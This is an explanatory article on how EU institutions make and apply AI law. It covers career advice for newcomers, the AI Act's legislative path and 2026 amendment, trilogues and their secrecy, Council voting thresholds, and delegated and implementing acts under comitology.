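# Learning how EU institutions make law before trying to influence EU AI policy

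## The advice, who gives it, and the institutions it concerns

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law that it amended in 2026. The European Commission proposes such laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union amend and adopt them. The Commission then writes many of the detailed rules, and national authorities do much of the enforcement. A small field of think tanks, campaign groups and training programmes tries to influence this work. People who prepare newcomers for the field advise them to learn how the EU makes and applies law before trying to change it.

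### The advice and its reading list

*Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the advice most plainly. The forum is the discussion site of a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, many of them by working on AI safety. The author claims long experience in EU AI policy and withheld their name to protect their reputation. Most of the post lists places to work, with the Commission's new AI Office at the top. It then gives general tips drawn from the author's career advice to dozens of people, and the first is to learn how the EU works. The author often met people who wanted to enter EU policy without understanding the basics of how Brussels works or knowing "the talk of the town". This is one adviser's impression, and the post gives no figures for how many newcomers had this problem or how much it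 harmed them.

The author then sets out what to read or watch, with times for most items:

- five short texts on Parliament's powers, Parliament's organisation, the Council, the Commission and the Council presidency (25 minutes in total)
- the law-making procedure (5 minutes of reading, or a 4-minute video)
- the EU's competences, meaning the areas in which the member states have given it power to act (4 minutes)
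- the Brussels Effect, the tendency of EU rules to shape what companies and governments do outside the EU (5 minutes)
- two newsletters, Risto Uuk's on the AI Act and Charlotte Stix's on European AI

The timed items add up to less than 40 minutes, so the author is asking readers to get oriented, not to become experts. The list has no separate item on the rules the Commission adopts once a law is in force, although the AI Office, the author's first career recommendation, starts its work at that point.

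The newsletters cover the part of the advice that an explainer on the institutions cannot. Uuk's newsletter was still running in 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* covers a breakdown in talks between Parliament and Council over that year's amendment. The day before a supposedly final session, Social Democrats in the German parliament sent their European colleagues a letter marked "VERY URGENT", urging them to oppose changes sought by the German chancellor, their own coalition partner. Someone who knew only that Germany has a vote in the Council would have missed this division within its governing coalition.

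Cillian_ (2023) had published nearly the same reading list, with the same timings, four months earlier in *Resources & opportunities for careers in European AI Policy*. That list was published on behalf of Training for Good, an organisation that trained people for careers in policy and other fields. The two lists are better counted as one recommendation than as two. The earlier one is longer, at about 80 minutes, because it also includes a 20-minute article on why the AI Act's Brussels Effect may be limited, a 13-minute video on EU history and a 10-minute text on EU careers.

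### How the training programmes apply it

Training for Good launched its EU Tech Policy Fellowship in 2022 for EU citizens who wanted to work on regulating AI and other new technologies. Fellows joined a six-week remote study group, with about four hours of reading and one hour of discussion a week, and spent a week in Brussels afterward. They then either took a placement of about three months with a host organisation or received help with job applications. One stated aim was "an understanding of the regulatory landscape in Brussels".

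In an undated curriculum for the Training for Good (TFG) Tech Policy Fellowship, the organisers estimated about 60 hours of study, with 60% on AI governance, 20% on cybersecurity and 20% on the structure of the EU and policymaking. The EU share, roughly twelve hours, had to cover the roles of the institutions, writing policy proposals, competition law, the Brussels Effect (with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the case study) and the law-making process (with the AI Act as the case study). If the five topics had equal shares, law-making received between two and three hours.

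For 2023 the organisers planned two weeks in Brussels instead of one. According to Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023*, the first week, in June, would come before the reading group on AI governance and focus mainly on understanding the "Brussels bubble", the circle of officials, politicians, lobbyists and journalists around the institutions. Fellows would draft policy proposals only in the second week, in September, an order that closely matches the advice.

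The fellowship then moved to a new organisation. Training for Good advertised for an executive director to launch Talos in 2024 with the fellowship as its main programme. The organisation is now called Talos Network and the programme is called the Talos Fellowship, according to Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. Talos Network now trains about 50 fellows a year, and most of its budget has historically come from Coefficient Giving, a US-based funder. Talos Network has announced a separate programme for people with at least ten years of experience, and in 2026 it was testing a track for fellows who want to found new organisations.

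The Talos fellowship consists of an eight-week online course called AI Policy Fundamentals, a seven-day summit in Brussels and, for many fellows, a paid placement of four to six months. In the spring 2026 round, the course ran from 28 January to 18 March and the summit from 21 to 27 March, with placements from April. Hosts include two think tanks, the Centre for European Policy Studies and The Future Society. The Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* names three fellows who joined that think tank in posts that Talos pays for.

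Law-making has no week of its own in the course outline that Talos Network published for the spring 2026 round. The outline has seven weekly topics:

- advanced AI and its risks
- regulatory approaches in the EU, the US and China
- the EU's wider digital rules, such as the Digital Services Act
- AI infrastructure and industrial strategy
- geopolitics and national security
- international organisations and other influential bodies
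- AI in the economy

The outline names only one sample reading for each week, so the full list may well include something on procedure. Fellows also learn about procedure in Brussels. *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025), a doctoral student's account of the spring 2025 round, mentions hands-on workshops on the EU policy cycle and on pitching new policy, and talks by people from the AI Office. Talos promises role-playing workshops and guest speakers on policy design, communications and implementation.

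None of these descriptions mentions comitology, the system of member-state committees that vote on many of the Commission's detailed rules. The programmes clearly teach fellows something about how the EU works, but their published material does not support stronger claims, such as that fellows leave able to follow a draft rule through a committee.

### Why learn the EU first

Campaigners give timing as a practical reason to learn the process. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, publishes a handbook for activists, *Activist Guide to the Brussels Maze 3.0*, which presents the life of a proposal as a series of chances to influence it. In it, McNamee, Fiedler and colleagues (2019) write that each institution has great influence at certain moments and is "very much a spectator at other moments". A good argument is wasted if it reaches a member of Parliament after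 the political groups have settled their compromise.

Older career advice on AI follows the same reasoning. In *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy*, JOMG_Monnet (2022) sorted the options by the stage the AI Act had reached. The post went up on 8 December 2022, two days after ministers had approved the Council's version and while Parliament was still negotiating its own. The author concluded that think tanks, national governments and parliamentary assistants could still improve the draft, and singled out Sweden, which was about to take over the Council presidency. A reader who did not know what a presidency does could not have used that tip. The usual timetable was an imperfect guide, though. The author expected work on a revision of the act to have an effect more than five years later, but the Commission proposed the first amendment within three.

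It also helps to know who drafts EU laws, because job titles don't reliably show this. *AI policy careers in the EU*, a 2019 guide, relies on interviews with people who had experience in the field, which its author did not. It reports that two or three relatively junior Commission officials may draft a given law, and that civil servants in the Council's working groups do most of the drafting of amendments there. A newcomer who writes only to commissioners and ministers will miss these people.

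Hadrien Pouget, an AI policy expert at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a different reason, which is about reading the law rather than lobbying on it. In *Institutional Context*, he argues that the AI Act borrows so much from common EU frameworks that nobody can properly understand it without knowing them. Readers without this background struggle to tell what is new in the act from what is established EU practice.

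The main framework is the New Legislative Framework of 2008, a template for EU product laws. A law that follows it states "essential requirements" in general terms, and European standards bodies then write technical standards that fill in the detail. A standard counts as harmonised once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, and a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer or an accredited outside body assesses it, and the manufacturer attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and chargers. National authorities inspect the market and remove products that break the rules.

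The AI Act applies this template to "high-risk" AI systems, and a newcomer could mistake features of the template for peculiarities of the Act. Pouget's example is the requirement for "suitable" risk management measures. EU product laws leave out technical detail on purpose, and the place to argue about what "suitable" means is the standards body, but a newcomer could read the word as weak drafting or a concession to a lobbyist. The 2008 template also allows self-assessment, which is often the default for lower-stakes products, but a reader might take it for a favour to AI companies. A campaigner who attacks either feature as an oddity of the AI Act is challenging the EU's general approach to products, which is a much larger task.

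Pouget's argument is convincing for high-risk systems but weaker for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The act covers these models in a separate chapter, and the Commission supervises them directly instead of relying on CE marks and national inspectors, so knowing product law is less useful for understanding that chapter.

### The three institutions

The Commission is the EU's executive. National governments nominate its 27 commissioners, one from each member state, and Parliament approves them. Only the Commission can formally propose a law under the standard procedure. Its staff work in departments called directorates-general, and the one for digital policy, DG CONNECT, is responsible for AI. The other departments review a proposal before the commissioners adopt it. McNamee and colleagues advise activists to look for allies in those departments, because the parts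 of the Commission often compete with each other.

Parliament is the only one of the three that voters elect directly. Its members sit in political groups, not by country, and specialised committees do most of the detailed work. For each proposal, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads its work on the text. Two committees shared the lead on the AI Act, with Brando Benifei as rapporteur for the internal market committee and Dragoş Tudorache for the civil liberties committee.

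The Council consists of national ministers, and which ministers meet depends on the subject; telecommunications ministers dealt with the AI Act. Officials from each country prepare the ministers' decisions in working groups and then in Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU and their deputies. Governments take turns holding the presidency for six months, and the country holding it negotiates on behalf of the rest. Two other bodies have similar names. The European Council brings together heads of state or government and does not vote on laws, and the Council of Europe is not part of the EU. Parliament and the Council are formally equal, but many of the people interviewed for *AI policy careers in the EU* thought the Council had more influence in practice, though some disagreed.

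Ministers usually decide by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, they adopt about 80% of EU legislation in this way. A Commission proposal passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least 55% of member states, which means 15 of the 27, vote in favour
- those states represent at least 65% of the EU population

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so any thirteen states can block a text by voting against it or abstaining. A smaller group can block it only if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together hold well over 35% of the population, but if they alone oppose a text, it still passes.

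*Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* reports that France and other member states pushed back against rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations on the AI Act. To judge how serious such opposition is, an observer has to count the states that would join it. The formal voting rule may understate the weight of the big countries. McNamee and colleagues noted in 2019 that, by unofficial practice, presidencies would not put a proposal to the vote if two large member states opposed it.

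### Regulations, directives and the AI Act

Most EU laws are either regulations or directives. A regulation binds everyone it covers in all member states, without any national law to put it into effect. The European Union's *Types of legislation* gives the example of the regulation that ended roaming charges for using a phone in another EU country. A directive sets a goal, and each member state then passes its own law to reach it. This difference affects where a newcomer should work. After a directive is adopted, the 27 member states still have real choices to make in writing their national laws. After a regulation, attention shifts to the Commission's detailed rules, technical standards and enforcement.

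The AI Act is a regulation that the Commission proposed in April 2021 and Parliament and Council adopted in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems such as those employers use to select job applicants, requires some other systems to be transparent to users, and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, and the AI Office, which is part of DG CONNECT, oversees the general-purpose models. A board of member-state representatives coordinates between countries, and a panel of independent scientists advises on the models. When the Commission proposed changes to the act on 19 November 2025, the obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Parliament and Council adopted the amendment,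 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in 2026, postponing some of the act's obligations.

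## How a proposal becomes law: the ordinary legislative procedure and trilogues

The EU passed both the AI Act and its 2026 amendment through the ordinary legislative procedure, its standard way of making law, which requires Parliament and the Council to agree on identical wording. Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the formal steps. It does not mention trilogues, the informal meetings of Parliament, the Council and the Commission where negotiators settle most of the final wording.

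### The steps in the treaty

Article 294, in the text that the European Union (2020) consolidated, allows up to three readings:

1. At first reading, Parliament adopts a position on the Commission's proposal. If the Council approves that position, it becomes law. If not, the Council adopts its own position and sends it to Parliament.
2. At second reading, Parliament has three months to respond. If it approves the Council's text or takes no decision, the Council's text becomes law. Parliament can also reject the text, which ends the procedure, or amend it. The Council then has three months to accept all the amendments.
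3. If the Council does not accept them all, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side has six weeks to agree on a joint text. Parliament and the Council then have six weeks to approve it at third reading, or the proposal fails.

The first reading has no deadline, and Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast. At second reading, Parliament needs an absolute majority, currently 361 of 720 members, to reject or amend the Council's text, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. A member who misses that vote in effect helps the Council. The Commission also has some leverage, because the Council must be unanimous to accept a second-reading amendment that the Commission opposes.

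Few proposals now get that far. First-reading agreements made up 28% of the laws adopted in 1999–2004 and 89% in 2014–2019, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. In 2019–2024 the share was 86% (355 of 415 laws). The other 60 laws passed at "early second reading", where the two sides agree after Parliament's first reading but before the Council's, and Parliament then approves the Council's text unchanged. Many of these were budget proposals on which the previous Parliament had already voted, so the slight drop was not a return to longer disputes. No law has gone to a third reading since 2013.

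*Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, traces the change to the Treaty of Amsterdam, which first allowed the two institutions to finish at first reading. Informal talks among a few people took less effort than formal ones, and they suited the Council, which was used to making deals in private. Parliament has another reason to settle early, because it needs an absolute majority to oppose the Council at second reading. In 2019–2024, at least three political groups had to combine to pass any law, and assembling an absolute majority against the Council would have taken still more compromises.

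A campaigner who saves an argument for the second reading will therefore rarely get to use it. The first reading can also last longer than its name suggests. The AI Act spent more than three years in the procedure, all of it at first reading.

### The Commission's draft

The Commission writes the first text, and outsiders usually have no official draft to read until it publishes the proposal. Before then, they can answer public consultations, such as the one the Commission held on its AI white paper in 2020, and talk to the officials in charge. Basic choices, such as whether to legislate at all and which existing framework to follow, are most open at this stage. Once the Commission had based the AI Act on the template for product laws, anyone who wanted a different structure had to persuade both Parliament and the Council to rebuild it.

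The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, with Thierry Breton as the responsible commissioner, according to the official record on EUR-Lex, *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206*. The Commission also had to consult several advisory bodies. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, gave its opinion that September, and the Committee of the Regions followed in December. Neither opinion binds the legislators.

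The final law can cover subjects that the published proposal leaves out. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) notes that Parliament and the Council added the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, among other changes. Someone interested mainly in large language models therefore had more to gain from following the next two years of negotiations than from reading the Commission's draft.

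### How Parliament and the Council prepare to negotiate

Parliament and the Council work on the proposal at the same time. In the Council, national officials examined the AI Act in the working party on telecommunications, the group Pouget identifies as responsible. The country holding the presidency drafts compromise texts, and the other governments comment on them. On 6 December 2022, ministers adopted a "general approach", the Council's position for negotiations with Parliament. Article 294 does not require a general approach, but adopting one lets the presidency negotiate before Parliament has finished its first reading.

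The general approach narrowed the definition of an AI system, excluded military and national security uses, and added provisions on general-purpose AI, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. Outsiders could influence it mainly through national ministries, but they had difficulty finding out which ones to approach because the Council has been slow to make its working papers public. In an inquiry that began in 2017, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Council was not systematically recording each government's position.

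In Parliament, the rapporteur writes a draft report with proposed amendments. Each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate for the group. Committee members then table their own amendments, and the rapporteur and shadows look for compromises that can win a majority. This stage is the most accessible to outsiders. They can offer exact wording to any committee member and then follow it through documents and meetings that are mostly public. More than four other committees gave opinions on the AI Act, so a useful ally could sit outside the two lead committees.

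In May 2023 the two lead committees approved a draft mandate by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The draft already included rules for general-purpose AI and foundation models, then the common term for models such as GPT. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the file back to the committees for negotiation.

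Parliament does not always need a full vote at this point. A committee can announce that it will negotiate on the basis of its own report, and a full vote follows only if enough members or groups ask for one. In 2019–2024 opponents challenged 20 of 187 such mandates and lost every time. After Parliament and the Council have fixed their positions, the best opportunities for influence are usually on points where the two texts differ. No negotiator has a mandate to push for an idea that appears in neither text.

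### Inside a trilogue

The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the chair or a vice-chair of the committee presides over it. Every political group can send its shadow rapporteur. The presidency negotiates for the Council, and a commissioner or senior officials represent the Commission. Parliament and the Council take turns hosting and chairing the meetings.

The AI Act went through five trilogues, in June, July, September, October and December 2023. IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* reported that the first was due on the evening of Parliament's vote. Sweden held the Council presidency at the time, but Spain took over on 1 July and negotiated for the Council in the other four trilogues. Outsiders who knew only the Swedish team had to find new contacts within weeks.

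Negotiators work from a table called the four-column document. The AI Act's definition of an AI system shows what goes into each column:

- the Commission's proposal, with its original definition
- Parliament's position, which followed the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries
- the Council's position, with its narrower definition
- the provisional compromise, which the negotiators fill in and revise as they go (the final act follows the OECD's revised definition)

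Staff of the three institutions do much of this work in technical meetings between the trilogues, where they settle points they consider technical and prepare the rest for the politicians. The line between technical and political is often unclear, and staff from two of the institutions also meet without the third. An adviser to a shadow rapporteur may therefore be a better contact for detailed wording than the member they advise. Compromises remain provisional until the whole text is settled, so negotiators can reopen an early concession to offset a later one.

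The Commission is supposed to help Parliament and the Council find agreement. Del Monte cites a researcher who argued in 2020 that it often defends its own proposal instead. In exceptional cases, it can withdraw the proposal. Parliament's negotiators must report to their committee after each trilogue. A 2019 study found that they did not always do so and that some reports had little substance. An outsider who relies on these public reports may miss the concessions that matter most.

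### The dispute over secrecy

Trilogues are held in private. ClientEarth's *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), from an environmental law organisation, objects that the public can see the opening positions and the final outcome but not the negotiations. The fourth column is the most useful text for anyone trying to affect the result, and the institutions have fought hardest to keep it from the public.

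Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, tested this in 2015 by asking Parliament for the tables from trilogues still in progress. Parliament found seven, released five in full and withheld the fourth column of the other two. It argued that the column contained only provisional drafts and early disclosure would make the institutions answer for wording that was not their official position. The Council and the Commission wanted a general presumption that the fourth column stays secret while talks continue, to protect the trust that lets each side make concessions.

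The General Court of the European Union, the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected that presumption on 22 March 2018 and annulled Parliament's refusal. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the judges held that trilogue tables are part of the legislative process, in which openness is the rule. They noted that Parliament and the Council usually adopt what the negotiators agree without substantial changes. An institution can still refuse a request, but it has to show a specific and foreseeable risk to its decision-making. According to the court's own summary, *The European Parliament must in principle grant access* (2018), the public gets this access "on specific request". The institutions do not have to publish each new version of the table.

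Timing limits the ruling's practical value. Parliament released De Capitani's missing columns in 2016, after legislators had finished the law, and the judgment came two years later. Under the EU's rules on access to documents, an institution normally has 15 working days to answer a request and another 15 to answer an appeal. In 2026, Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the Digital Omnibus on AI six weeks after Parliament's mandate, about as long as those two periods combined.

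Parliament has since been more open than the Council. It publishes its mandates and the names of its main negotiators, and by its own account it granted every request for negotiation documents in 2019–2024. In two resolutions in 2023, it called on the other institutions to comply with the judgment. But the tables remain scattered across databases, and the institutions still do not routinely publish them during the talks. De Capitani planned another lawsuit, according to Agence Europe's *Mr De Capitani to bring new case on access to documents*. An Ombudsman inquiry that began in October 2023 concluded that the Council and the Commission were still applying the exceptions too broadly.

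There is a reasonable case for some privacy, since negotiators will make fewer tentative offers if they must defend each one in public. Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, accepted in her 2015 inquiry that the four-column document could stay private until the end of the procedure. Citizens could then check how a law came about, but only when it was too late to use the document to influence it.

### From a deal to a law, and the three-country example

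Once negotiators reach a deal, the member states' ambassadors vote on it in Coreper. The Council then promises by letter to approve Parliament's position if Parliament adopts the agreed text. Parliament's lead committee votes on the deal as a whole, and then the full Parliament votes. Members can still propose amendments, but adopting one would reopen the negotiations. The Council then approves the text, the presidents of both institutions sign it, and the EU publishes it in the Official Journal. Once there is a deal, outsiders can support or oppose it but have little chance of improving its wording.

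Opposition in the Council can still delay or change a deal. In the same month as the AI Act deal, negotiators agreed on laws about platform workers and companies' duties to check their supply chains. Neither deal won a qualified majority at first. Governments approved both in March 2024, after further negotiations, and Parliament had to accept a narrower scope for the supply-chain law.

The AI Act seemed to face the same danger. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Negotiators nevertheless reached a deal that included binding rules for general-purpose models on the night of 8 to 9 December, after more than 37 hours of final talks. It was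 still unclear whether the three governments could stop it.

The official population figures for votes in 2024, from the Council of the European Union (2023), were:

| Country | Share of EU population |
|---|---|
| Germany | 18.72% |
| France | 15.11% |
| Italy | 13.25% |
| Total | 47.08% |

The other 24 states held 52.92% of the EU's population, short of the required 65%, so the three could have blocked the act on population alone. But a blocking minority needs at least four states, so a vote of 24 to 3 would have passed it.

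The deal would have failed if the three and any fourth country, however small, had voted against it or abstained, because the three were already far above the 35% threshold. Austria was a plausible candidate, since IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* lists it among the countries with reported reservations.

On 30 January 2024 Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, announced that Germany would support the agreement. France and Italy together had 28.36% of the EU's population, so to block it they needed at least two more states with over 6.64% between them. Austria and Poland would have been enough. Germany's support largely removed the threat of a block, and on 2 February the ambassadors approved the deal unanimously.

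A source told Agence Europe that there were few last-minute changes, according to *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The three governments therefore seem to have gained little in those final weeks. Their opposition may have softened the rules earlier, during the December trilogue, but the voting figures don't show whether it did.

Parliament approved the act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 21 May. It was published on 12 July and entered into force 20 days later.

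### The faster amendment of 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI followed the same procedure in about a fifth of the time. The votes below are listed as for, against and abstaining.

| Step | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Parliament's mandate | 14 June 2023 (499–28–93) | 26 March 2026 |
| Provisional deal | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
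| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 (523–46–49) | 16 June 2026 (423–57–174) |
| Council approval | 21 May 2024 | late June 2026 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
| Publication | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |

The AI Act took almost 38 months from proposal to signature, and the amendment took less than eight. Laws adopted at first reading in 2019–2024 took 20 months on average, excluding those Parliament handled under its urgent procedure. The amendment was much narrower than the original act, and the legislators had to finish before the August start date they wanted to postpone.

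Even so, the talks broke down once, in the episode that brought the "VERY URGENT" letter from German Social Democrats. A&O Shearman reports that the two sides had expected a deal in late April but still disagreed about Annex I, the AI Act's list of products that already fall under EU safety laws. The final text also amends the EU's machinery regulation, which the title of the Commission's proposal did not mention, so anyone following only the laws named there would have missed a change that mattered to machinery makers.

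The short timetable made some contributions almost useless. The Committee of the Regions, for example, adopted its opinion on 7 May, the day of the deal. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), the official record of Parliament's June vote, states that the new position replaces the amendments of 26 March. A reader who finds the March text first could easily mistake Parliament's opening position for the law.

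Official summaries can also get dates wrong. The European Parliamentary Research Service says Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) confirms that Parliament did not hold its final vote until 16 June. The Official Journal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shows that the amendment was signed on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk obligations would have begun six days later.

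## What is decided after a law is passed: delegated acts, implementing acts and comitology

The AI Act leaves many decisions to the Commission, such as changing the list of high-risk uses or setting common rules for national testing schemes. The Commission makes these decisions through delegated acts and implementing acts. Both are binding, but Parliament and the member states have different powers over each.

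### Why a law leaves decisions to the Commission

Passing a law takes too long for legislators to keep its technical details current. For example, under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less computation, so the figure will go out of date. Legislators therefore gave the Commission the power to amend it.

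The Treaty on the Functioning of the EU provides two ways to hand over such decisions. Under Article 290, a law can let the Commission supplement or amend its "non-essential elements" by delegated act, but the law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. Under Article 291, member states carry out EU law themselves, but where they need to do so in a uniform way, the law gives the Commission implementing powers. A delegated act can change the wording of the law, for example by setting a new computing threshold, while an implementing act settles how to apply the existing wording.

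It is often unclear whether a measure supplements a law, which calls for a delegated act, or settles how to apply it, which calls for an implementing act. In a 2014 case about biocides, the EU's Court of Justice left the choice largely to the legislators. They often disagree, because Parliament can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act, while national governments vote on most implementing acts in committee.

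Neither delegated nor implementing acts can decide the essential points of a law. The AI Act's list of banned practices, for example, can change only through new legislation. When legislators wanted to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, they added the ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Delegated acts, step by step

Article 97 of the AI Act sets the conditions for delegated acts, and the EU institutions' 2016 agreement on better law-making adds rules on consultation. The usual sequence is:

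1. The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts appointed by the member states. They give advice but do not vote. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as these experts and can send experts of their own to the meetings.
2. The Commission publishes the draft on its website for public feedback, normally for four weeks.
3. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
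4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The act enters into force if neither objects, or sooner if both confirm that they won't.

Either Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act alone, but the Treaty sets a high threshold. Parliament needs 361 votes, the same absolute majority as at second reading, so members who are absent or abstain in effect support the Commission. In June 2026, 231 members voted against the Digital Omnibus on AI or abstained. If all of them opposed a delegated act, they would still be 130 votes short.

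The Council needs a qualified majority to object to a delegated act, whereas it needed one to pass the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy therefore needed only one more country to block the AI Act. To veto a delegated act, on the same population figures, they would need at least 12 more countries with about 18% of the EU's population.

A veto also applies to the whole act, because neither institution can amend it. Anyone who wants different wording has to persuade the Commission before it adopts the text.

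Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power itself, by the same majorities. The Commission then can't adopt further acts under it, but those already in force remain valid. The original powers last five years from 1 August 2024, and those added in 2026 last five years from 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before they expire.

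### What the Commission can change in the AI Act

After the amendments in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Commission's delegated powers cover:

- the exemptions that let some systems in listed areas escape high-risk status (Article 6)
- the list of high-risk uses in Annex III (Article 7)
- technical documentation, conformity assessments and the declaration that a system complies (Articles 11, 43 and 47)
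- the threshold and criteria for systemic-risk models (Articles 51 and 52)
- the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must prepare (Article 53)
- limits on high-risk obligations where product laws already give equivalent protection (Article 2(13), new in 2026)
- the categories of AI system for which outside assessment bodies can be approved (Article 30, new in 2026)

The 2026 amendment did not change Article 7 or Article 51. Article 7 limits how the Commission can change Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use within one of these areas if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed, but it cannot add a ninth area. A campaigner worried about a new kind of hiring software could therefore ask for a delegated act, but covering a use outside the eight areas would require a new law. The Commission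 can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall.

Article 2(13), which may matter sooner, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where product laws, such as those on medical devices or toys, make some of the AI Act's obligations unnecessary. The acts must not reduce the overall level of protection. Deciding which rules are "equivalent" will involve policy choices, and companies and campaigners have less than a year to influence them.

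### Implementing acts and the committee vote

Article 98 of the AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces online as *Art. 98 AI Act*, has only two short paragraphs. It gives the Commission a committee to assist it and applies the examination procedure in Regulation 182/2011, often called the Comitology Regulation. A newcomer who reads only the AI Act will not learn how the committee votes or what its vote can stop.

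Such committees consist of representatives of the member states, with a Commission official in the chair, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)465* (2024) explains. The chair does not vote. The Commission sends the members a draft, normally at least 14 days before the meeting, and they can suggest changes until they give an opinion. They vote by qualified majority, with the same thresholds as in the Council. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out what follows:

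| Opinion | How the committee voted | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Qualified majority in favour | It adopts the act |
| Negative | Qualified majority against | It cannot adopt the act, but can revise it or appeal |
| No opinion | No qualified majority either way | It may adopt the act, with three exceptions |

In three cases, "no opinion" blocks the draft:

- the draft concerns one of a few sensitive areas, including taxation, financial services and human health or safety
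- the law that gave the Commission its power rules out adoption without an opinion
- a simple majority of the committee's members opposes the draft

The AI Act does not use the option of writing an exception into the law itself. The health and safety exception could plausibly cover some drafts under the act, and any 14 of the 27 countries can use the simple-majority exception, however small they are.

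A blocked draft may still become law. The Commission can bring a revised version back to the same committee or refer the original to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again, usually through more senior representatives. The Commission may adopt the act if the appeal committee gives no opinion, and only a qualified majority against the draft in that committee stops it. Fourteen small countries can therefore delay a draft and press for changes, but they can't stop the Commission from adopting it.

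Committees rarely reject drafts. In 2024 the agriculture committees gave 84 positive opinions, no negative ones and two "no opinions", according to the European Commission. The climate policy committees gave 20 opinions, all positive. In DG CONNECT, the department responsible for AI, the committees on communications, radio spectrum and electronic identification gave ten in total, all positive. None of these drafts went to the appeal committee. Food safety has been more contentious, with governments repeatedly split over genetically modified crops, so these figures don't represent every field. The Commission's report on committee work in 2025 came out on 10 September 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Trabajo de los comités en 2025* (2026).

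Governments may influence drafts even when few are rejected. An official who expects to lose a vote has good reason to change the draft beforehand, and the figures leave out such changes because they cover only the final opinions.

### Implementing acts under the AI Act

The Commission used this procedure in March 2025 to set up the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Article 68, which the 2026 amendment did not change, requires the panel and lists its tasks. It also required the implementing act to set out how panel members can alert the AI Office to risks from general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair.

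The Digital Omnibus on AI both added and removed implementing powers. The Commission must now set detailed common rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. Every country must have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027. The Commission may also adopt rules on how companies under investigation by the AI Office get access to the Office's file.

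Legislators removed three other powers, reasoning that the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. The original act required the Commission to adopt an implementing act with a template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. It also lost its powers to approve, by implementing act, codes of practice for general-purpose models and for labelling AI-generated content. It will instead assess whether the codes are adequate. In all three cases it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. Governments can still give their views, but they no longer have a committee vote that could block the text.

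### Who can influence each kind of act

| | Delegated act | Implementing act (examination procedure) |
|---|---|---|
| Member states before adoption | Their experts advise | Their representatives vote |
| Parliament before adoption | Can send experts to meetings | Can object only that the draft exceeds the Commission's powers |
| After adoption | Parliament or the Council can veto | Neither can veto |
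| Outsiders' main contacts | Commission drafters, national experts, members of Parliament | Commission drafters, national officials on the committee |

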